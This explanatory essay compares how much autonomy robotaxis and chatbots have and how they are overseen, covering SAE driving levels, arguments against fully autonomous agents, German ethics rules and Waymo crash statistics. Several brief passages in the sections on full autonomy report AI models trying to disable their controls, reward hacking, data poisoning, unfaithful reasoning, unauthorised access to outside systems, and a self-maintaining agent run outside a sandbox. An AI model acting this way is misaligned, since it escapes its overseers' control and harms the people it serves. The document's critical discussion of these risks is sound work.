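# Limits on autonomous AI in public life: oversight and control of chatbots and self-driving vehicles

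## What it means for a car or a chatbot to act on its own

Driverless cars and chatbots are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that deal directly with the public without a human operator checking each action before it takes effect. A robotaxi is a hired car that operates with no human driver on board. A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, and a companion chatbot can also meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions. Driverless cars share public roads with people who never chose to ride in them, and chatbots hold conversations about illness, love and despair. Both raise the question of how far companies should let such systems act without a human in charge, and under what limits.

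The everyday use of "autonomous" doesn't reliably show how much a system acts on its own. People use the word both for a car that keeps to its lane while the driver watches and for a car with an empty driver's seat. They seldom use it for a chatbot, although nobody supervises the chatbot's replies as they appear.

### Autonomy and ability

Automation is the broadest term and means using a device, such as a washing machine, to do work that a person would otherwise do. Capability is how well a system performs, and autonomy is how far it acts without its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something that developers choose. The paper is about AI agents, software that takes actions such as browsing the web or editing files for a user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A mediocre agent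 can have a great deal if its developer gives it a simple, well-defined job and leaves it running.

They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only whatever prompts the action, so the word can apply to machines as well as people. In practice, a system's agency depends heavily on its tools. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. It has little agency but much autonomy. An agent that has many tools but often stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

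Feng and colleagues treat a system's autonomy as something people decide, rather than a direct result of its ability. A company can keep a human driver in a car that drives well alone, or remove the driver from one that does not. This matters for policy because it means disputes about limits are not only about how good the technology has become. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy and ability still affect each other, since a system that performs badly will make poor use of its autonomy.

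Other writers define autonomy differently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) traces one meaning to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that definition, a driverless car would be less autonomous if it followed a detailed map from its maker, even with nobody at the wheel. This definition has little bearing on supervision, though it may be a good test of learning. Researchers also still disagree about what a system must be able to do to count as an "agent", as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*.

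### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

The vocabulary for cars is more exact. The usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers, and usually known as J3016. It defines six levels of automation, which differ in which parts of the driving are done by a person and which by a machine. Driving here includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

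| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
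| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person on standby | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

A feature counts towards a car's level of automation only if it does part of the driving for a sustained period. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0.

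For supervision, the important line is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed together, but it cannot recognise some events on the road, so the driver has to watch the whole time. From Level 3 upwards, the car has what SAE International calls an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving while engaged. The person in the driver's seat at Level 3 may stop watching but must stay ready to respond to an alert, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. At Level 4 nobody has to respond. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes between needing to drive, when prompted, "to maintain safety" and needing to drive to reach the destination. A Level 3 user may have to take over for safety. Someone using a Level 4 motorway feature has to take over only to reach her destination,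 so if she sleeps through the alert at the end of the motorway, the car should bring itself to a safe stop.

Three terms describe where these systems work and what happens when they can't. The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a feature is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Fallback* is the response when equipment fails or the car is about to leave that domain. At Level 3, the person on standby is responsible for the fallback and may continue driving the car. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to perform it alone by bringing the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In the standard's example, a car in a city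 centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. Stopping in the current path of travel can also qualify, although a car stopped in a traffic lane may still be in danger or in other people's way.

A car is at Level 2 when a highway feature keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. A robotaxi is at Level 4 because it needs no driver but serves only a mapped-out area. That restriction keeps it out of Level 5 however well it drives. A distant employee may advise the robotaxi when it requests help, which SAE International calls remote assistance, but the car still does all the driving. Strictly, the level applies to the feature in use, not the car, since one car can offer Level 1 cruise control and a Level 4 parking feature on the same trip.

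The levels describe what the person and the car are each supposed to do, not how well the car does its part. The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it intends the feature to do, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, the one on standby to take over. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle even while a test driver sits in it, ready to grab the wheel. A higher level also doesn't imply more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the Level 4 definition for decades, and a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

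Many of the people who rely on the J3016 scale misread it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale, and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what its audience understands. They also concluded that a clearly better replacement would be hard to devise. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people apply it to anything from a single assistance feature to Level 5. Another reason is that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

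### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values that its developer has tuned on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of answers makes the model more likely to produce replies that people find helpful. When a user sends a message, the software combines it with the conversation so far, the company's written instructions and sometimes stored notes about the user. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Nobody at the company writes the reply, and nobody approves it, because the words start to appear within seconds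 and a popular service sends out far more of them than any staff could read. Human approval would also make users wait and expose their private conversations to a stranger. Companies instead control chatbots through training, written instructions, automatic filters that can block a message or a reply, and sometimes a review of conversations afterwards.

A chatbot that only converses has little power to act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot without any tools, with the robotaxis of the American company Waymo. It scores each from 0 to 5 for "efficacy", which combines the size of the effects a system can have with the kind of environment it works in: simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system can change the world only through people. Waymo's car got a 4 because it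 is a heavy object moving among other road users and its actions are hard or impossible to reverse. The chatbot got a 2. It could influence what people think and decide, but it could not book, buy or move anything by itself. A chatbot's score goes up when it has tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could operate a computer, got a 3.

Their scores for autonomy are more debatable. They placed Waymo's car near the top of their scale and ChatGPT-3.5 well below it, reasoning that a human has to start each of the chatbot's tasks and verify its output. That describes a programmer who asks for code and then tests it much better than it describes a lonely or frightened user who asks whether anyone would miss him. Only that user can verify the reply before it influences him, and he may be in no state to do so. Feng and colleagues' definition has a similar problem, because it measures the user's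 involvement, and in a conversation the user is involved at every turn. An ordinary chatbot can therefore score low on autonomy under both accounts while having almost no supervision from anyone but its user when it replies. A low score should reassure people only if it is clear who the supervising human is and whether that human is also the one at risk.

### Three kinds of harm

Physical harm is injury or death. A robotaxi that misjudges a cyclist's speed, turns across her path and breaks her collarbone has caused it.

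Emotional harm is distress, or a dependence the person would find painful to break. Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year, and then an update changes its manner so much that he grieves as if for a friend and cannot sleep. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2023 classification by Morris and colleagues that lists one-sided relationships among the dangers of digital companions.

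Psychological harm is deeper and longer-lasting damage to a person's mental health or beliefs about the world. For example, a woman half suspects that her neighbours are spying on her, and a chatbot agrees with her for weeks. Months after she stops using it, she is still certain that they are spying. The tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of the truth is called *sycophancy*.

Emotional and psychological harm differ in degree, and a single case can move from one to the other. Self-driving cars and chatbots can each cause both physical and psychological harm. A crash can leave a survivor with a lasting fear of traffic, and a conversation with a chatbot can lead to physical injury if the user acts on it.

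### A robotaxi trip and a late-night conversation

When a robotaxi carries a passenger across a city, other drivers and pedestrians can see the car, the passenger can feel it swerve, and its cameras can show a distant employee the street. But when someone at home tells a chatbot that life has become pointless, only that person sees the exchange as it happens. The company's computers process every word and a filter may flag some of them, but quite possibly no other person ever reads the conversation.

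The passenger can ask the car to stop, though SAE International's scheme allows the system to delay. The remote employee can suggest a way around an obstacle but does not brake or steer. Neither can do much to prevent a collision that develops in a second or two, so the driving system has to prevent it alone. A chatbot user has more control than any passenger because he can close the application whenever he likes, but his state of mind may be what keeps him typing. A friend who knew what was happening might well interrupt, and would often have time to, because harm of this sort tends to build up over hours or weeks, even if no single message looks alarming.

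A car crash leaves a damaged car at a particular time and place, and there is usually somebody to call an ambulance. Broken bones mostly heal, though deaths are permanent. Harm from a chatbot conversation may have no clear moment when anyone discovers it. Distress can pass and dependence can ease with help, but a false belief may persist after the chatbot that encouraged it is gone. The company can correct the model overnight so that the next user gets a better reply, but the correction can't help a person who has already acted on the old one or reverse a suicide.

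## The argument that no AI system should be fully autonomous

If developers decide how much autonomy a system has, as Feng and colleagues hold, they can also choose to stop short of the maximum, and a government could insist that they do. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to stop short. They wrote as researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, and they had in mind mainly agents that run on large language models. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

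- The more control people cede to a system, the more risks to people arise from it.
- Some of those risks are grave, and they include death.
- Keeping some human control lowers the risks at an acceptable cost.
- Therefore nobody should develop an agent to which people have ceded all control.

Mitchell and colleagues sort agents into five levels, according to how far the language model determines what the program does. At the first level, the model produces text and the program prints it. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides which step to take next and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent, at the fifth level, writes new code and runs it. Below that level, developers have written every function the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An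 agent that writes its own functions could open a route that no developer foresaw, and might get around the controls on it. This difference explains why the line belongs at the fifth level and not the fourth, which a steady rise in risk would not explain.

Some of the harms that opponents of full autonomy foresee are mundane. An agent with access to its user's bank account for shopping could also empty it. An agent that operates a computer's screen and mouse can delete files or impersonate its user without setting off an alarm, because its actions look like the user's. For the gravest harms, opponents cite a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The example is a good reason to keep a person in charge of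 irreversible decisions when there are a few minutes to check, but a car about to hit a pedestrian doesn't allow that much time.

### What a review of products and promises can show

To support the premise that risk grows with autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues searched research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles for statements about what agents are and what good or harm they do. They then sorted the promises and dangers under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each value would be affected at each of the five levels of autonomy. An inaccurate model at the tool-using level picks the wrong tool. In an agent that takes many steps, one error leads to another, and a fully autonomous agent might produce results unrelated to what anyone wanted. The researchers found that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each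 level, while for efficiency and helpfulness to the user, benefits and risks rise together.

A review like this can show that harm might happen in many different ways, but not how often it does. Mitchell and colleagues worked out the direction of each trend by reasoning from examples. They didn't count incidents at each level of autonomy or compare agents with people doing the same work, and they call their list of values a starting point. Their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" also fits poorly with their own tables, which list automating complex processes from end to end as a benefit. They seem to mean that the benefits aren't worth the harms, but that depends on the size of each, which a list of values can't establish.

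In 2026, AI agents accessed real outside computer systems without authorisation. Actual events, as well as foreseeable ones, now support the premise that risk rises with autonomy, at least for agents with tools and a network connection. These events don't show how much risk each further step of autonomy adds, and they provide little evidence about driving. There, the alternative is a human driver who also makes fatal mistakes, and robotaxis' crash records directly challenge the premise.

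Mitchell and colleagues list addiction, misplaced trust and emotional entanglement among the dangers of humanlike behaviour, and they accept that these can arise at every level of autonomy, including the lowest, where a program only produces text. People can come to depend on a companion chatbot that has hardly any autonomy by this measure, so limiting autonomy would do little to protect them.

The premise that human control lowers the risk is also open to doubt. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs.

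### Machines that set their own objectives

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden reach a similar conclusion from a different definition of full autonomy. They borrow three levels of autonomy from a 1990 scheme by Zeigler. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people have set for it, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They define full autonomy as level 3 without responsible human oversight, so they don't object to a system that sets its own objectives while a responsible person oversees it.

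They give twelve arguments and begin with the threat to human existence. A system that could replace its goal might adopt one that is disastrous for people. They cite Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that leading models tried to disable the controls on them when a prompt strongly urged them to pursue a goal. That finding is worrying, but it is weak evidence that machines choose their own objectives, because the goal came from the researchers and the models chose only how to pursue it. A level 1 system could be dangerous in the same way.

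Several of the arguments concern training. Reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to earn a higher score, can produce *reward hacking*, in which the system earns the score in a way its designers did not intend. Models also learn prejudice and deceit from human data. Attackers can plant false examples in that data, and fewer than 50 have sometimes been enough to make a system misbehave when triggered. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its answer. Adewumi and colleagues see this as a reason for oversight, but it also makes oversight harder, because the reasoning is one of the few things a supervisor can read.

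Other arguments in the paper have little to do with full autonomy as the paper defines it. Job losses, for instance, come from systems that do what their owners want. The paper mentions teenage suicides in its argument about blind trust, which requires only a persuasive program and a trusting user. It also cites counts of AI incidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. These counts stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose sharply from February 2023, to more than 600. They are based on news reports, so they would rise with the number of users and with press interest even if each system stayed as safe as before. They also don't separate supervised systems from unsupervised ones.

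Adewumi and colleagues then answer six counterarguments, some more convincingly than others. One counterargument is that human involvement slows progress. They reply that removing people leaves them redundant and without a sense of worth. This is a real harm, but they don't weigh it against any harm from slower progress. They don't object to a milder version of the counterargument, in which automation proceeds alongside retraining and social insurance, because it keeps people involved.

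Some researchers would rather make AI friendly to humanity, starting with the first system. Adewumi and colleagues respond that developers already try to do this, and that the usual method, training on people's ratings, has led to sycophancy and reward hacking. Others trust in laws and company testing. OpenAI, for example, had more than 100 outside experts look for weaknesses in GPT-4o before release. Adewumi and colleagues welcome such work but say that it guarantees nothing. They are right, though the same is true of human oversight. A related hope is that agents will learn to coordinate with people and avoid interfering with their goals. Adewumi and colleagues answer that an agent able to change its own goal might stop doing so, and that oversight is possibly the best protection against that.

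The two remaining counterarguments are philosophical. Hooker and Kim (2019) held that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical, because autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense means acting on universal moral principles rather than desires. Adewumi and colleagues object that people are autonomous and still go to war. A Kantian could reply that people who start unjust wars aren't acting autonomously. A stronger objection is that nobody knows how to check whether a given machine meets Kant's standard. Finally, some writers doubt that a rational machine would ever change its ultimate goal, since the change would defeat the goal. Adewumi and colleagues side with Totschnig (2020), who regards the ability to reconsider one's goals as a mark of intelligence. If the doubters are right, a ban on unsupervised machines that set their own objectives would do no harm, because there would be nothing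 for it to forbid.

The scope of the ban depends on the meaning of "responsible human oversight", which Adewumi and colleagues leave developers and others in each field to define. An employee who samples last week's chatbot conversations might count as an overseer, or the overseer might have to be someone who can stop a reply before it goes out. Companies and their critics could both endorse the principle and still disagree about nearly every product.

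### Which systems a ban would cover

Neither definition resembles the one for cars, SAE International's Level 5 or "full driving automation". Applied to three kinds of system, the definitions give these results:

| What "full" means | Robotaxi | Chatbot that only converses | Agent that writes and runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running new code beyond set constraints (Mitchell and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, unless its developer confines it |
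| Setting its own objectives without responsible human oversight (Adewumi and colleagues) | No | No | No, if a person sets the task |
| Driving wherever a typical driver could cope (SAE International) | No, it serves a limited area | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A robotaxi runs software that its company installed. It doesn't write new code during a trip, and people set its objectives. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) describes how a self-driving car's planner normally picks a path. The planner adds up penalties for each candidate path, based on safety, comfort, progress, energy use and lane keeping, and takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers decide how heavily each penalty counts by trying out test scenarios. The car does adapt to traffic, which puts it at Zeigler's level 2.

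A chatbot that only converses is at the lowest of Mitchell and colleagues' levels, and its developer also sets its objectives. Chatbots with tools are harder to place because they define the top level in two ways. Their table includes any agent that creates and executes new code, whereas their text also requires the code to go beyond predefined constraints. Suppose a chatbot writes a ten-line program to add up a user's expenses and runs it on an isolated computer. The chatbot is fully autonomous under the table's definition, so a ban would remove an ordinary convenience, but it isn't under the text's definition, because the isolation is a constraint. The text is surely closer to what they intend. Elsewhere, they also use "fully autonomous" for driverless vehicles being tested, which write no code.

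The stricter reading covers only agents that can write and run code without confinement, which is a fairly small group. The closest example of a machine that sets its own objectives may be the agent in *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026), which has a drive to maintain itself and operates outside any sandbox, in the real world of people, services and money. One could still argue that the experimenter chose that drive. Masumori is wary of releasing the full code because it could be misused.

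A ban under either definition would therefore still allow robotaxis and companion chatbots. Defining a system as fully autonomous whenever it acts unsupervised would prohibit them, but it would also prohibit driverless airport shuttles. For cars and chatbots, the useful part of the argument is its claim that ceding control adds risk, which needs to be tested separately for each kind of system.

### The case for greater autonomy

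Some researchers want more autonomy, though they often mean something different by it. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, call an agent fully autonomous when it keeps learning on its own initiative, without engineers retraining it. They argue that training can't anticipate everything in the real world, so an agent must be able to notice what is new to it and adapt. For example, a delivery robot that first encounters snow in November may need to adapt before an update due in March. Adewumi and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues themselves identified two dangers: the agent may meet its performance targets while making wrong decisions, and adapting may itself be unsafe. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) also favours work towards such learning, but it describes fully autonomous, broad learners as "probably decades away" and treats the trade-off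 between autonomy and controllability as a central problem.

Mitchell and colleagues also report the larger benefits that supporters of full autonomy hope for. A fully autonomous agent might help scientists understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that could do most of what people can, might help with hunger or climate change, and some expect it to be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a machine if anyone builds it. Their reply works only if a machine that capable can exist without being fully autonomous, and nobody has been able to test this.

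*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes a middle position. It criticises the "autonomy-first" assumption that less human involvement is always better, but it calls full autonomy for language-model agents only *premature* at the present stage of development. Adewumi and colleagues set no such time limit on their objection, because they argue that some of their reasons will never expire. The difference matters to a regulator because a company can answer an objection about unreliability with evidence that its system is reliable, but no amount of evidence would answer a permanent objection.

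Programmers have found a practical compromise. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defends letting an agent work in a loop, repeating its steps without asking permission for each one. In a public collection of these loops, 36 per cent include human approval, mostly before the agent destroys something, spends money or touches live or outside systems. The reasoning is that users trust a plausible plan too easily, so the check should come at the step that nobody can undo. It is not yet known whether loops written this way work better in practice. The approach also depends on knowing in advance which step is dangerous. A programmer can mark the command that deletes a database, but nobody can mark in advance the moment before a collision, or which message might matter in a long conversation with a despairing user.

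### Choices over life and death

A separate objection is that some decisions about who lives and dies should be made by a human being who can understand what is at stake. On this view, handing them to a machine is wrong even if fewer people die as a result.

BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) is the best-known official treatment of the argument. It contains 20 rules drawn up by an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, theologians and industry and consumer representatives, appointed by BMVI, Germany's federal transport ministry. The commission considered a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and can either steer over the cliff or drive on towards them. If the car is driving, a programmer has made that choice beforehand, or a learning system makes it on the spot. The programmer may well have chosen what most people think right, but a stranger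 has still decided in the abstract whether this particular man dies. The commission thought that the man would no longer be governing himself at the moment when it mattered most. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, summarised the objection as "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university in Munich.

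The commission concluded that no one can program a response to a true dilemma that is beyond ethical question. It forbade software to distinguish between possible victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or to offset one victim against another. It allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries if it lowers the risk for every road user equally, because nobody knows beforehand whom the rule will harm. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom no one can name in advance. These positions are hard to combine in software, because a car that always minimises expected injuries will sooner or later turn towards one person to avoid three. The commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, and its members couldn't agree on what should happen when all of those people are already in danger.

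One reply to this objection comes from an essay on the research platform AI4Europe (2021), which discusses the claim that cars will have to decide over life and death. The essay argues that an ethics for machines rests on a confusion about what machines are, and that ethics should address the people who design and use them. This rebuts the idea of a car weighing up lives, but it is less effective against the German commission's objection, which was largely about the people who write the software.

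Another reply, which Wang notes, is that the real ethics of automated driving lies in how a car spreads small risks in ordinary traffic, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way, rather than in dilemmas. Engineers already make those choices when they set the planner's weights, and according to Wang nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible view of who should bear how much risk. If this is right, delegation happens on every trip, and people can inspect and argue about the weights, which they can't do with a driver's reflexes.

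The loss of self-government is also smaller in a robotaxi than in a private car. Bus passengers already leave such decisions to somebody else, and the children on the hillside never had a say in what a human driver would do. The objection must be different for chatbots, because a reply to a suicidal user doesn't trade one life for another. The objection there is that the user's life may depend on a reply that was not chosen by a human who understood the stakes.

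Some writers also defend delegation outright. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law require machines to administer and enforce it, and by implication the law of war. Riesen (2022) makes a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues respond by asking whose laws these would be and how anyone would verify the weapons' reliability.

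Germany's BMVI commission itself asked for conditions on automated driving, not a ban. It made licensing depend on a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated driving must promise less harm than human driving. If that condition was met, the commission held, accidents that no technology can prevent were not a reason to keep automated vehicles off the road. One of its rules requires autonomy in an emergency, when the vehicle must reach a safe condition without human help. The commission thought it ethically questionable to force people to use automated cars, but also that society might have a duty to introduce them if they could prevent enough harm. Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017) records that the report appeared on 20 June 2017, a day before a new German law on automated driving took effect. Traffic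 Technology Today reported that the cabinet adopted a plan to carry out the results.

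## The argument that driverless cars should be allowed because they crash less

In 2017 the German ethics commission could only ask that automated driving promise less harm than human driving. Robotaxis have since driven far enough for researchers to test the promise, and supporters of driverless cars now rest much of their case on the crash record. Their reasoning goes like this:

- Human drivers kill and injure a great many people.
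- A particular driving system causes less harm per mile than human drivers do in the same conditions.
- A government should permit whatever causes less harm, unless it has a strong reason not to.
- Therefore a government should permit that system to operate in those conditions.

This claim covers only one system, on the kinds of road where someone has measured its crash rate, so it is narrower than the claim that driverless cars should be allowed.

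Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people and injured 2.3 million in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Alcohol, which can't impair a machine, played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. But in 2020 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, estimated that sharper perception and never being incapacitated would prevent only about a third of crashes. To avoid the rest, engineers would have to program cars to put safety first, as the institute's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* explains. The premise that driverless cars cause less harm per mile therefore needs evidence for each system.

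Supporters also argue that driverless cars help people who cannot drive. When Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone in August 2026, Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed "better independence and greater accessibility for blind riders". Chris Justl of Epilepsy Foundation Texas expects the same for people whose medical conditions keep them from driving. Waymo published both statements, and neither includes a count of the extra trips. This benefit is separate from safety and can even conflict with it. If a blind woman takes a robotaxi to see a friend she would otherwise not have visited, her trip replaces no human driver and adds a little risk to the road. Most people readily accept that risk when a sighted person makes the same visit.

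### Waymo's figures and the human benchmark

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. They also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

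Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes. If that is 82 per cent of the human total, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles respectively. The same calculation for serious crashes gives about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Three is a small count, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference. A fleet whose true average was nine over that distance would have three or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time, and nine would still be 84 per cent below the human figure. Waymo's count could rise a little, because the company relies on police reports to grade these injuries and lists a case as unknown until the report arrives.

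The 1,026 is an estimate that depends heavily on Waymo's method. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including very slight ones. In 41 per cent of the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 60 per cent of human drivers' property-damage crashes or 32 per cent of their injury crashes.

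To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic counts from the areas where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's records resemble a single driver's, so comparing them with the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, it raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 per cent that go unreported.

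That last correction comes from a national estimate and may not fit these cities, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be nearly three-quarters. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and it finds an 82 per cent reduction in those. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages.

In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It estimated that number from the difference between two crash rates. Waymo cautiously assumed one injured person per crash, but it also assumed that every robotaxi mile replaced a mile driven by a person, which may overstate the benefit. Robotaxis travel many miles empty, and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. The empty miles are unlikely to cancel the benefit, because at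 Waymo's own rates a robotaxi would have to drive between five and six miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose.

### Checks on Waymo's figures

Quartz reported in July 2026 that critics have asked for more independent evaluations because so much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The most independent one so far is *Rise of the machines* (2026), which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger wrote with funding from IIHS and have submitted to a journal.

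Waymo scales up the human figures to allow for unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues narrowed down the robotaxi reports. They removed duplicates from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and read the descriptions of the remaining 977 incidents. They discarded those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off or with no real collision. For each of the 736 left, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75). Its rate of injury crashes, of which it had 14, was 81 per cent lower.

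Three researchers judged whether somebody would have called the police to each crash, and at least two of them had to agree. They consider their method cautious because they counted every "maybe", but their own check casts doubt on that. It found signs of police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes marked "yes", 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 16 per cent of the "noes". Because 577 crashes were marked "no", these percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. However, officers may attend without filing a report, and a stranded robotaxi probably attracts them. Even if Waymo's count should be higher in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64 per cent below the human one.

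The police-reportable crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. In San Francisco it was only 35 per cent lower, yet Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about how often humans crash. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. Its last column divides the IIHS figure by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes, as Waymo's method does.

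| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Human drivers, according to Teoh and colleagues | The same, corrected for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

The two benchmarks are nearly the same for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars are busiest. Waymo's choice is probably the better match for its driving, but it greatly affects the result because San Francisco accounts for over half of the human crashes in Waymo's total. Using the corrected IIHS rate for that city alone lowers the overall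 reduction from 82 to about 70 per cent. Dropping the correction for unreported crashes as well lowers it to about 56 per cent. Waymo's cars still crash less than human drivers under all of these benchmarks, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 82 per cent.

Waymo's method was peer reviewed in an earlier study of its own, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 56.7 million rider-only miles with human driving for eleven types of crash. The reviewers could examine the reasoning, and outsiders can repeat the analysis because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. This was also true in the figures to June 2026, when Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of this type and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was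 smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169.

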